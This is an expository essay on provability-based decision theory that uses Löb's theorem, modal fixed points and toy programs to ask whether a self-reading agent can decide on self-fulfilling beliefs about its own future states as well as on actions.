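# Choosing one's own future states: self-fulfilling beliefs as decision targets in provability-based decision theory

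## Programs that prove things about themselves

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Provability-based decision theory is a small branch in which the agent is a computer program that reasons about its choice by searching for mathematical proofs. It developed from about 2010, mostly on the forum LessWrong and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Most of its tools come from mathematical logic.

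A program that can read its own source code can prove things about itself, including what its memory will contain later in its run. Its code may be such that holding one of these beliefs makes the belief true, roughly as a person who settles on "I'll be at the station at six" then goes to the station. One view is that the program, considered as an agent, decides on such a belief in the same sense that it decides on an action. A more familiar view is that the agent decides only on actions, by proving what each would lead to. A third view uses probabilities instead of proofs, and the agent chooses among the probabilities that would stay correct once it held them. Comparing these views requires a model of the agent and some logic.

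### An agent inside a world

The usual model goes back to a short forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010). It describes a world with an agent inside it, both written as deterministic Python functions that take no input. agent() returns a whole number that encodes an action. world() calls agent() and returns the utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. agent() can read the source code of both functions.

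Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars for certain. Slightly rearranged, the program is:

```
def world():
    closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
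    open_box   = 1000    if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

The first call to agent() represents the predictor, and the second represents the choice. Both calls run the same code, so they return the same number.

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that this is an odd control problem. An engineer's control problem normally includes a control variable and a rule for how the outcome depends on it. Here world() has no parameters. Its code completely determines its output, and the same is true of agent(). The agent has to work out any dependence between the two by reasoning. A comment under Slepnev's post extends this to a case where world() calls two differently written programs and the agent runs as a third. If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, it can decide exactly as before, even though the code of world() no longer contains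 the agent.

Slepnev had the agent search for proofs of what each action would lead to, and admitted in the comments that this procedure is completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent can know its own code perfectly and still consider actions other than the one it takes.

The model assumes that a program can get hold of its own source code. It can do this through a technique that programmers call quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores a quoted piece of text, along with instructions for rebuilding the whole program from it. It therefore doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The same technique works in English: *Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"* Following this instruction reproduces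 it exactly.

A program can use quining to treat its own code as data like any other, according to *Modal combat*, an article on Arbital, a site of mathematical explainers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a paper about programs that read each other's code before playing a game, uses the word "quining" for two formal results that make this kind of self-reference possible. These are Kleene's recursion theorem, for programs, and the diagonal lemma, for sentences of arithmetic. According to the lemma, for any property C that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that arithmetic proves "B holds if and only if B has property C".

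### States, and why the agent may not know them

Slepnev's post concerns only the number that agent() finally returns, but beliefs about oneself require a more detailed description of the program. A *program state* is the full contents of a program's memory at a given step, including the record of which instruction comes next. A *state proposition* is a statement that the agent's program is in a given state, or kind of state, at a given later step. Examples are "at step 40,000 the output register holds a 1" and "at step 9,000 the list of accepted theorems includes T". Under these definitions, an action is also a kind of state, since "agent() returns 1" is a claim about what the memory holds when the program halts.

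We can settle a state proposition by running the program to the step in question and looking at its state. Each step is a mechanical operation on a finite memory, so the record of the run is a finite object that anyone can check line by line. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, covering zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and proof by induction. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024), which argues more broadly that the incompleteness theorems are about computation first and arithmetic second, gives a condensed demonstration that PA can represent every computable function. A statement about the 40,000th step of a program can therefore be translated into a statement about numbers, and the record of the run can be translated into a PA proof of that statement or of its negation.

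The agent may still not know the answer while it deliberates. To learn its state at step 40,000 by simulation, it would have to finish simulating 40,000 steps of itself before reaching that step, and those steps include the simulation itself. A proof that only transcribes the run would also come too late. A shorter proof may exist, and Löb's theorem is one source of such proofs, but there is no guarantee of one for every state proposition.

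A second obstacle would remain even with more computing time. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has proved that returning 1 leads to a million and that returning 2 leads to a thousand. It still cannot prove that it will return 1 from the fact that its code picks the better option. As a commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out, that step needs the premise that no conflicting theorem will turn up later in the search, such as one that promises even more for returning 2. The premise holds if the agent's proof system is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Nesov's follow-up post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, explains that the agent can therefore prove that its action equals one of the available constants, but not which one.

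### Provability and its rules

□x means that x is provable in the agent's proof system, which is PA unless stated otherwise. In arithmetic, □x is the claim that some number encodes a correct proof of x. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivial truth, so □⊥ means that the system is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Provability-based models use □x to represent "the agent believes x".

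The logic that governs □ goes by the name GL, after Gödel and Löb. Verbrugge (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, builds it from ordinary propositional logic and three principles:

- **Necessitation.** If the system proves A, it also proves □A. A finished proof is a finite object, and checking it is something arithmetic can do.
- **Distribution.** □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, put end to end, make a proof of B.
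- **Löb's axiom.** □(□A → A) → □A. This is Löb's theorem restated inside the system, and it is the only one of the three that looks strange.

These principles also imply □A → □□A, meaning that whatever is provable is provably provable. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not justify "if A is true then A is provable", which fails for many sentences of arithmetic.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical statements. GL is also decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem, while PA has no such procedure. *A primer on provability logic*, a forum post for people working on these decision problems, notes that they needn't memorise the axioms, because they can argue informally about what PA proves and carry the result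 over to GL.

□x is true if x has a proof of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues accept this idealisation for convenience, because proofs about programs that call one another get untidy when one has to track proof lengths. Logicians already know versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, so the results should carry over with suitable limits. The Arbital article uses a more explicit idealisation. Its agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops, so they can find out at once whether a search for a proof would succeed.

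### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether sentences equivalent to their own provability are provable. Gödel had already shown that a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability is true but has no proof. Henkin's case looks undetermined because the sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither assumption leads to an obvious contradiction. Three years later, Martin Löb showed that Henkin's sentences are provable by proving the more general result that if a system proves □x → x, then it proves x.

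The proof needs one specially built sentence and a few routine steps. If the system proves □x → x, then each line below is a theorem of the system.

1. L ↔ (□L → x). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then x".
2. □(L → (□L → x)). Take the left-to-right half of line 1. It is a theorem, so by necessitation it is provably a theorem.
3. □L → □(□L → x). Distribution moves the box inside. Given a proof of L, there is a proof of "if L is provable, then x".
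4. □L → (□□L → □x). Distribution again, applied to the right-hand side.
5. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, then it is provable that L has one.
6. □L → □x. Line 5 supplies the condition that line 4 was waiting for.
7. □L → x. The assumption □x → x turns the "x is provable" of line 6 into plain x.
8. L. Line 7 is word for word the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
9. □L. L is now a theorem, and necessitation applies to it.
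10. x. Lines 7 and 9 together.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. The earlier lines hold for any x and show only that a proof of L would yield a proof of x.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question, because a sentence equivalent to its own provability satisfies the theorem's assumption, that □x → x is provable, and is therefore provable. Gödel's second theorem also follows. When x is ⊥, Löb's theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency, □⊥ → ⊥, also proves ⊥. The assumption matters for decision theory because an agent's design can make it true. If the agent's code brings x about whenever it finds a proof of x, then □x → x is provable.

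The theorem also shows how unusual □ is as a model of belief. Logics of knowledge often take □A → A as an axiom, because whatever one knows is true. PA proves □A → A only when it also proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it seems misguided to compare the strength of the two notions or to combine them in a single system. Reading □x as "the agent believes x" is therefore the decision theorists' choice, and the logic alone gives no reason to think that everything true of provability is true of belief.

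### Fixed points

A program that acts on what it can prove about itself has a circular description. Let x be the statement that the program takes a certain action, and suppose the program takes that action exactly when some condition on the provability of x holds. Then x ↔ A(x), where A(x) is a formula that contains x. Circular descriptions are often useless because they don't determine whether x is true. For example, x ↔ ¬x has no solution, and x ↔ x holds whether x is true or false.

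The difficulty disappears when every occurrence of x in a formula A(x) lies inside a box, as in ¬□x or □(x → y). Such a formula is called *modalized* in x. It has a fixed point, which is a sentence H that does not contain x and for which GL proves H ↔ A(H). The fixed point is unique in that GL proves any two of them equivalent. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin established this independently in 1975, and most published proofs include an algorithm for finding H. The theorem extends to several sentences defined in terms of one another, so it covers a program with several possible outputs.

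An agent specified this way therefore has exactly one behaviour consistent with its specification. Barasz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier approach, in which each program's move depended directly on the other's move, with no box in between. Under that approach, many interesting cases had several fixed points or none, so it did not amount to an algorithm.

### Working out a sentence depth by depth

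A simple way to find these fixed points without proofs is to use possible worlds, which here are just places where sentences are true or false. The worlds form a chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a world's number is its *depth*. □x is true at depth n if x is true at every depth smaller than n.

No depth is smaller than 0, so every statement of the form □x is true at depth 0, even □⊥. Depth 0 represents the possibility that the system is inconsistent and proves everything, which the system cannot rule out by its own means. If x is modalized, its value at depth n depends only on values at smaller depths, so we can work upward from depth 0.

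The values always stop changing at some depth. □x is true at a given depth only if x is true at every smaller depth, so once x fails, □x is false at every greater depth. A boxed statement can therefore switch from true to false once and never switch back, and a formula with only a few boxes can change only a few times. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states that the values of a formula with n boxes are constant from depth n onward. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* relies on the same fact when it notes that an agent defined by such a formula must eventually behave the same way at every further depth of the chain, no matter what its opponent does.

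The value that persists is the sentence's actual truth value. PA is in fact consistent, and □⊥, □□⊥ and the rest of that series are all false. At each world on the chain, some member of the series is true, but the first true member comes later in the series as depth increases, so deeper worlds more closely resemble the actual state of affairs. A sentence built only from ⊥, boxes and ordinary connectives is a theorem exactly when it is true at every depth, including depth 0.

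Three sentences illustrate the method. The calculations for the first two come from Arbital, and the same rule solves the third. The entries give the value of x.

| Definition of x | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 and beyond | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ↔ □x | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| x ↔ ¬□x | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ (the system is consistent) |
| x ↔ □¬x | true | false | false | □⊥ (the system is inconsistent) |

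The top row shows Henkin's sentence. At depth 0, □x is true because there are no visible worlds where x could be false, so x is true. At depth 1, x is true in the only visible world, so □x is true again, and the same reasoning applies at every greater depth. Since x is true at every depth, it is provable, as Löb's theorem implies.

The middle row is Gödel's sentence, where x is equivalent to the negation of □x. At depth 0, □x is true, so x is false. From depth 1 onward, □x is false because x is false at depth 0, so x is true. The persisting value of x is therefore "true", but x has no proof because it is false at depth 0.

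In the bottom row, x is true exactly when ¬x is provable. At depth 0, ¬x counts as provable, so x is true. That makes ¬x false at depth 0, so □¬x is false from depth 1 onward, and so is x. In reality x is false, but the system cannot prove ¬x because ¬x is false at depth 0.

The sentences in the last two rows look like descriptions of a program, yet PA can neither prove nor refute them. This is consistent with the earlier claim that running a halting program settles every state proposition about it, because □ is an idealisation. No halting program can check whether a proof of *any* length exists, so none satisfies x ↔ ¬□x exactly. A halting program can, however, search all proofs up to a million symbols long and switch on a light if it finds no proof that the light will come on. If PA proves only truths, the search fails and the light comes on. This can be proved in PA by transcribing the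 run, but every such proof is longer than a million symbols. The truth that is unprovable in the idealised model is therefore, for an ordinary program, only unprovable within the program's own limit.

The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* teaches a method based on Kripke frames, which are sets of worlds together with a record of which worlds can see which. It uses worlds to keep track of levels of quotation, so depth in a frame does not represent time. In a game between two programs, the first level is what really happens, the second is one player's picture of the other, and the third is the other's picture of the first inside that picture. Each level is a proof about what someone can prove. The post expresses the hope that such frames will one day read like a game tree, with moves and replies, but calls this a fantasy.

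A state proposition specifies a time by its step number. "At step 40,000 the output register holds a 1" has a value at depths 0, 1 and 2, and all of these values concern step 40,000. So the bottom row of the table, which goes from true to false, does not describe a program that does x briefly and then stops.

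## Deciding by making a belief about oneself true

An agent that reasons about its own code usually can't infer whether "agent() returns 1" is true. But because the statement is about its own decision, the agent can determine its truth "any way it likes" (*Controlling Constant Programs*). The return value is only a small part of what the program's memory holds during a run. Perhaps the agent can determine the truth of statements about its other states in the same way, including the states in which it holds beliefs.

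### The argument

At its strongest, the argument that it can goes like this:

1. A belief that the agent will hold is a feature of a later program state. If the agent keeps its beliefs in a list, then believing T at step 9,000 means having T on the list at step 9,000, and "T is on the list at step 9,000" is a state proposition.
2. The agent's code determines that state. The program takes no input, so nothing else could.
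3. The code can therefore contain an instruction of the form "if you find a proof of x, bring x about", where x is a state proposition.
4. The agent can read this instruction in its own source code and prove that it works, so □x → x is provable. When the proof comes from an instruction like this, □x → x is the *enactment condition* for x, and x is *enactable*.
5. By Löb's theorem, x is provable as well.
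6. The agent's search finds a proof of x. The agent now believes x, and the instruction makes x true.
7. So x is true because of how the agent's code responds to the belief that x. When an agent decides to return 1, "agent() returns 1" is also true because of how its code responds to its reasoning. If the agent decides on its action, then it decides on x too, and x is a *decision target*.

Step 4 needs no special axiom. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* supposed that an agent needs an axiom to get from an argument for an action to the statement that it takes the action. The reply was that this is how the program works, so it is already part of the agent's definition. Step 6 requires the search to find the proof before the step that x describes.

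Only Step 7 goes beyond programming and logic. The best reason to accept it is that the moment of halting has no special status. Suppose x is the proposition that a register holds a 1 at step 40,000, and someone adds a last line to the program that returns the contents of that register. Now x describes an action, although the agent settled it in the same way as before.

No published source appears to make this argument in full, so the steps above are a reconstruction. The 2010 remark about statements that an agent can make true or false as it likes concerns only the agent's decisions. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* comes closer. It considers statements that an agent must eventually believe, by Löb's theorem, once it believes that believing them would make them true. There are many such statements, and the post tentatively suggests that the agent's real decision is which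 of them to adopt. *FixDT* applies a similar idea to probabilities and treats actions as the parts of the world that respond to what the agent expects. Neither post singles out the agent's own later program states.

### Rain and the beach

The agent can't make the belief "it will rain" true. Suppose the world program includes the weather, so that "it will rain" translates into a sentence of arithmetic. The agent's code could include the instruction "if you find a proof that it will rain, do X", but no action X would make it rain.

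The formula □x → x doesn't by itself distinguish enactable states from the weather. If PA proves only truths, then □x → x is true for every x, including rain. If the weather program is simple enough for PA to prove that it will rain, then PA also proves □x → x for rain, because a conditional is provable whenever its second half is. In that case the agent first proves that it will rain and then derives the conditional, whereas with an enactable state it derives the conditional from its own code and the belief comes afterwards. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x exactly when it proves x, so the agent's own states differ from the weather in where the proof comes from.

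*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, another forum post, denies that beliefs about one's own actions are special. It compares "I will go to the beach this evening" with "it will rain this evening" and "snow is white", and argues that all three are true or false depending on how things turn out. A person's actions are part of reality, just as snow is. The post points out that the belief about the beach could turn out false if a tsunami closed the beach, or if the believer caught a cold, did not feel like going when evening came, or realised that they had never really wanted to.

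This seems right as an account of truth, and the argument in steps doesn't conflict with it. A state proposition is true if the program is in that state and false otherwise, whatever anyone believes. The beach examples do count against the idea that a belief about one's own action guarantees itself. The tsunami can make the belief false because being at the beach isn't a state of the believer's program. The cold and the change of mood can make it false because other conditions in the believer's "code" can override the plan, so □x → x isn't provable. A program can lack such exceptions and prove that it lacks them, but it's doubtful that any person could do the same.

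The post's author also objects to the order of events. On the ordinary account, people believe they will go to the beach because they have decided to go. A commenter agrees that a decision is distinct from a belief about it, and warns that anyone who makes decisions because of beliefs about those decisions will run into "Löbian traps". In the argument above, the belief does come before the act, but the instruction for what to do with the belief comes before both. If the decision lies in that instruction, then the belief follows from the decision, as the author wants, and the act follows from the belief.

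This makes it sound as if the code has settled everything in advance and left nothing for the agent to do. The same commenter answers with an example of two computations: F, which is complicated, and G, which adds 10 to F's result. If F comes out as 5, then G is 15. In a clear sense, G's result depends on F's, and so does the truth of "G is more than 14", even though it seems odd to say that 15 "depends on" 5. F could be a person making a decision and G the outcome. F determines its own result, even though only one result was ever possible.

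### Two states and four programs

A small example, which doesn't come from the literature, makes it easier to see what settles the outcome. A program will end up in one of two states, W, worth 10, or R, worth 3. Let w be the statement that it ends up in W, and r the statement that it ends up in R, so that r is equivalent to ¬w. The code is:

```
if provable("this program ends up in W"):
    enter W
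else:
    enter R
```

The program enters W exactly when w is provable, so w ↔ □w, which is Henkin's sentence again. One half of the equivalence, □w → w, is the enactment condition, and w follows from it by Löb's theorem. The program therefore finds a proof that it will end up in W, enters W and gets 10.

Swapping the two states gives the code "if R is provable, enter R; otherwise enter W". Then r ↔ □r, and the same proof with r in place of w shows that the program enters R and gets 3. The numbers 10 and 3 don't appear in either program or either proof. Löb's theorem applies equally to the good state and the bad one, and the first program does better only because its code puts W first.

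The first program doesn't prove r as well, even though it goes to R when it has no proof of w, because PA can't prove the conditional □r → r. Since w is a theorem, a proof of r could exist only if PA were inconsistent, and in that case the program would still find its proof of w and enter W. The conditional is therefore equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, which is true but which PA can't prove. In general, a consistent system can't prove enactment conditions for two incompatible states, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove that the program ends up in both. *On decision-prediction fixed points* raises the worry that an agent with many self-fulfilling beliefs might end up with contradictory ones. Under the provability model, this can happen only if the proof system is inconsistent.

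The code can also respond to a belief by making it false. With "if W is provable, enter R; otherwise enter W", the program ends up in W exactly when w is not provable, which makes w a Gödel sentence. PA doesn't prove w, so the search fails and the program enters W without ever believing that it will. At most, it can prove that it will end up in W if PA is consistent. The table adds the corresponding program for R.

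| Code | Equivalence | What the program can prove | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| If W is provable, enter W; otherwise R | w ↔ □w | w | W (10) |
| If R is provable, enter R; otherwise W | r ↔ □r | r | R (3) |
| If W is provable, enter R; otherwise W | w ↔ ¬□w | neither w nor r | W (10) |
| If R is provable, enter W; otherwise R | r ↔ ¬□r | neither w nor r | R (3) |

These programs have their preferences built in by hand. A more general program would hold a list of states with their values, sort it from best to worst, and enter the first state on the list that it can prove it will enter. With only W and R on the list, this comes to the same thing as the first program. But suppose the list also has a state V, worth 100, that the program has no way to enter, because any attempt leaves it in R:

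```
if provable("this program ends up in V"):
    try to enter V      # fails, and leaves the program in R
elif provable("this program ends up in W"):
    enter W
else:
    enter R
```

This program ends up in R, although one would expect it to give up on V and settle for W. At depth 0 everything counts as provable, so the program tries V and lands in R. At depth 1 neither V nor W is provable, because the program reaches neither of them at depth 0, and so it enters R by default. The same holds at every greater depth. The program doesn't reach W because □w → w is no longer provable. To derive w from □w, PA would have to prove that the search for V fails. Since PA can prove that the program never reaches V, that search could succeed only if PA were inconsistent, so PA would have to prove its own consistency.

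An unreachable entry at the top of the list therefore reduces the program's score by 7. This case is easy to repair. If the code first looks for a proof that the program never ends up in V, and drops V from the list when it finds one, then w ↔ □w holds again and the program gets its 10. Still, besides being willing to act on a belief, the agent has to be able to prove that it would, without assuming that its own proof system is sound.

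### Endorsement and fatalism

The four programs in the table respond differently to beliefs about themselves, which can be read as a difference in values. The fullest version of that reading is a comment on a November 2025 post by Abram Demski. The post compares Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma, a related result that LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma* describes as simpler. Demski uses "reliability" for □x → x, the property that believing x implies x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) uses "trustworthiness" for the property that a group will cooperate if it verifies that it will. Critch points out that this isn't trivial, since the verifier may have bugs and a group may fail to understand itself.

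The commenter prefers to call □x → x "hope for x". On this reading, the agent endorses x by being willing to enact x in response to believing it. Löb's theorem then implies that endorsing x in this way is enough to bring it about, before the agent has any other evidence for x. If x is bad, the agent shouldn't have this property, which the commenter then calls "harmful fatalism" and describes as "following along with destiny rather than choosing it".

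The second program in the table is a fatalist in this sense. It enters the worse state because it finds a proof that it will, but the proof exists only because the program would respond to it that way. The commenter considers the opposite policy, □x → ¬x, and notes that it only keeps the agent from *believing* the bad x. The fourth program, for example, would go to W if it proved that it was going to R, so it never proves this and goes to R by default. An agent that wants to avoid R needs code that leads somewhere else when there is no proof either way.

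The commenter is right that an enactment condition reflects a value judgement, since someone or something had to put W ahead of R in the code. But the formula alone doesn't show a value judgement. The program with the unreachable state V can prove that it will end up in R, so it can also prove □r → r. Yet it ranks R last, and no line of its code makes it enter R in response to a belief about R, so it would be strange to say that it hopes for R.

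Another objection is that a single agent that can enter W directly gains nothing by going through a belief. A program consisting of the single line "enter W" does exactly as well as the first program in the table, and it can also prove w. The commenter replies that the belief is supposed to help with the endorsement, because it should be easier to decide on x if one already believes x. That matters most when several agents have to act together and each controls only its own part. For a single agent, going through a belief mainly offers a description of deciding that covers both beliefs and actions.

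Fatalism can also involve proofs that come from someone else. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, a forum post, describes someone who receives a verifiable proof of what they are going to do. They can ignore it and do something else, in which case the situation was never possible. The chicken rule builds this kind of defiance into an agent. A proof from outside could be the reason for their behaviour only if they deferred to such proofs, which the post calls "no way to live". A commenter doubts that anyone could simply ignore the proof, since someone clever enough could search for one compelling enough to make its own prediction come true.

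The programs in the table support the post's author, at least within the model. Anyone can work out a valid proof that the second program will end up in R and give it to the program, which will then end up there. Nobody can do this to the fourth program, because no such proof exists if PA is consistent. The proofs available about a program depend on its code, including its policy for responding to proofs. The commenter's objection has more force against people, who take in many kinds of input besides proofs, whereas these programs take no input at all.

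Philosophers who don't use provability draw a related distinction. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, contrasts two ways of reaching a view of one's own future, by prediction from evidence and by decision from practical reasons. Using the philosopher Tyler Burge's idea of a default entitlement, it argues that until something shows us to be wrong, we may go straight from our reasons for doing something to the view that we will do it. It rejects the position, held by some philosophers, that decision must also rest on evidence that one reliably does what one takes oneself to have reason to do.

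By this standard, the proof of w looks more like a prediction, because it uses facts about what the code does and not about what W is worth. The practical reasons appear only in the ranking. The program also has nothing like a default entitlement, since it can't conclude that it will end up in W until it has proved that it would act on that belief. The program with the unreachable state fails for this reason, and it would get W if it could simply assume that it would follow through.

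### Provability in place of stored beliefs

All of this treats □x as "the agent believes x". *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), a draft by the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The first program in the table meets this test reasonably well, because once it has found a proof of w it acts on w, much as a person acts on a belief. But □x only means that a proof of x exists in PA. If one exists, □x is true before the program starts, and even if the program never looks for the proof. A stored belief enters memory at some step, perhaps too late to be useful, and a later step may delete it.

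Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, cites the logician Raymond Smullyan on the parallel between logicians who believe things and systems that prove them. The parallel depends on how well the believer reasons. In *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, Smullyan imagines an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. An islander tells a visiting logician, "You will never know that I'm a knight." This can create a paradox only if the visitor reasons about it, and the visitor might just say "That's interesting" and never think about it again. To rule this out, Smullyan defines a "reasoner of type 1", who believes every tautology and who believes Y whenever they believe both X and "if X then Y".

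The proof of Löb's theorem relies on these conditions, and also on the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. PA satisfies the conditions, but a list of sentences in a computer's memory may not. A program whose list lacks these properties can contain the instruction "if 'I will end up in W' is on the list at step 9,000, enter W; otherwise enter R" without Löb's theorem having any bearing on it. Either the sentence is on the list and the program ends up in W, or it isn't and the program ends up in R. The instruction allows both outcomes, and the list is accurate in both. Which one occurs depends on how sentences get onto the list.

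The model with □ therefore leaves out the choice between beliefs, which seemed central to deciding by believing. With stored beliefs, there may be several that would each come true, and the agent could pick one. With □, the equivalence w ↔ □w has only one solution, and any choosing is already built into the code. *On decision-prediction fixed points* allows the agent more freedom. It assumes that the agent is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Löb's theorem determines what the agent will eventually believe, but "in the meantime, the agent may choose its beliefs". The post calls this weird, because beliefs shouldn't be arbitrary, but gives a familiar example. People who think they are competent may work on their abilities and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent may never try.

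The same post claims that akrasia, or failing to do what one thinks best, shouldn't exist in an agent that can predict itself well enough. A commenter disagrees, describing a person as two agents, one that writes blog posts and one that likes lying in bed and at least partly controls the body. Predicting the second agent's behavior doesn't stop it. The commenter seems to be right about programs. If the code that controls actions never reads the list of beliefs stored by another part of the program, then none of those beliefs is self-fulfilling, however accurate they are.

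If PA proves only truths, using □ for belief also makes false beliefs impossible. This is strange for a model of belief, and it hides a problem with choosing one's own beliefs.

### A belief state and its content

Let b be the statement "at step 9,000 'it will rain' is on the list". An agent can enact this state proposition if its code contains the instruction "if b is provable, write 'it will rain' on the list at step 9,000". Then □b → b is provable, b follows by Löb's theorem, and at step 9,000 the agent believes that it will rain. The agent has decided on the *state* of having the belief, but this has no effect on whether the belief's *content* is true.

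A belief is self-fulfilling only if the agent's code can produce the belief state and being in that state leads to what the belief is about. The belief "I will end up in W" meets the second condition if the code acts on it. Belief in one's own competence partly meets it by encouraging effort, though effort can fail. The belief about rain doesn't meet it at all.

An agent should therefore rank the belief states it could enter by what they lead to. If it ranked them by how good their contents would be, it would do best to write "world() returns a million" on its list and stop there. Suppose the agent will carry an umbrella if and only if "it will rain" is on the list. Carrying the umbrella lowers its utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 5. Having the belief on the list then raises its utility by 4 on a rainy day and lowers it by 1 on a dry day. Which state is better depends on the rain,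 which the agent doesn't control, so it still needs to find out whether it will rain.

If the agent also reasons from its list, a false belief can do worse than make it carry an umbrella it doesn't need. Suppose the agent writes down "it will rain" and later proves that it won't. If it accepts every logical consequence of its list, as Smullyan's reasoners do, it can then derive anything, including that it will end up in W and that it will end up in R.

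The toxin puzzle in philosophy involves the same gap. Someone offers a large prize for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the following afternoon. The winner doesn't have to drink it. Most people feel that they couldn't form the intention, because they know they would have no reason to drink once midnight had passed. Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* argues that drinking can be rational, using "reflexive" decision models that represent how the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions. Whether a program could have the intention and then not drink depends on what counts as an intention. If an intention is a sentence on a list, the program can write it down before midnight and delete it afterwards. If it is a fact about what the code will do in the afternoon, the program has the intention only if it is going to drink.

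In the W and R example, the values 10 and 3 were given. An agent usually has to work out such values by reasoning about what would follow if it were in each state, including the states it will never enter.

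## Deciding by proving what each action leads to

On the standard view in provability-based decision theory, the agent chooses only its output. It uses its beliefs to determine what each possible output would lead to, and returns the one with the best consequences. Because the agent evaluates its options itself, the programmer doesn't have to put W ahead of R in the code.

### From mathematical intuition to proof search

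The view grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. It has preferences about how certain programs run, one of which may be the physical universe. If a program calls S, choosing Y changes how that program runs. The choice also affects any program that calls a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S. Dai calls effects of this second kind logical consequences. The algorithm works out the expected utility of each Y and returns the best one. Its memories are part of the input, and it chooses only Y.

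One of Dai's examples shows what "updateless" means. A reliable predictor called Omega flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it has $100 either way. Dai's algorithm pays even after it has seen heads, because its calculation still includes the tails case. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe this as choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent first picks the best policy, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has seen.

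Dai left the work of finding each Y's consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", without specifying how it would do this. Nesov's version, called *ambient control*, has no input string, and the agent doesn't need to know where it is in the world program. The agent has control wherever it can infer that its decision makes a difference. *Controlling Constant Programs* warns against writing the agent's action into world() as an explicit parameter. In Newcomb's problem the prediction always matches the action, but someone who reads a program written this way is tempted to vary the parameter while holding the prediction fixed, which makes taking both boxes look better by a thousand dollars.

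Slepnev built on Nesov's idea and replaced the intuition with an explicit procedure. The agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". When the search ends, it returns the A paired with the largest U it has found. In Newcomb's problem it returns 1, which means it takes only one box.

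Most of these theorems have false premises, since agent() only ever returns one number. It may seem that the agent could prove anything it liked about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose it proved that returning 2 leads to 1,000 and also that returning 2 leads to 2,000. It could then prove that returning 2 implies a contradiction, and therefore that returning 2 leads to a billion. It would return 2 on the strength of that theorem, although PA had just proved that it doesn't return 2. If PA is consistent this can't happen, provided that the length limit leaves room for the extra steps. The theorem the agent acts on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting. (The argument doesn't exclude spurious proofs that make a good action look bad, which need separate treatment.)

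### Logical causality

With no limit on proof length, the search becomes a formula, and its smallest case fits on one line. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, considers an agent with one yes-or-no choice, a, and one outcome it wants, o. (cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name.) The agent chooses "yes" exactly when it's provable that "yes" implies the outcome:

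a ↔ □(a → o)

Since a occurs only inside the box, there is exactly one solution for any given o. The post works out four cases.

| The outcome o | Condition for a | Fixed point | Agent's choice | Does o happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (happens anyway) | □(a → ⊤) | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ (never happens) | □(a → ⊥) | □⊥ | no | no |
| a (happens if the agent chooses "yes") | □(a → a) | ⊤ | yes | yes |
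| ¬a (happens if the agent chooses "no") | □(a → ¬a) | □⊥ | no | yes |

The conditions for ⊥ and ¬a both reduce to a ↔ □¬a, whose fixed point is □⊥. In reality □⊥ is false, so the agent chooses "no". It gets the outcome it wants in every case except the one where that outcome is impossible.

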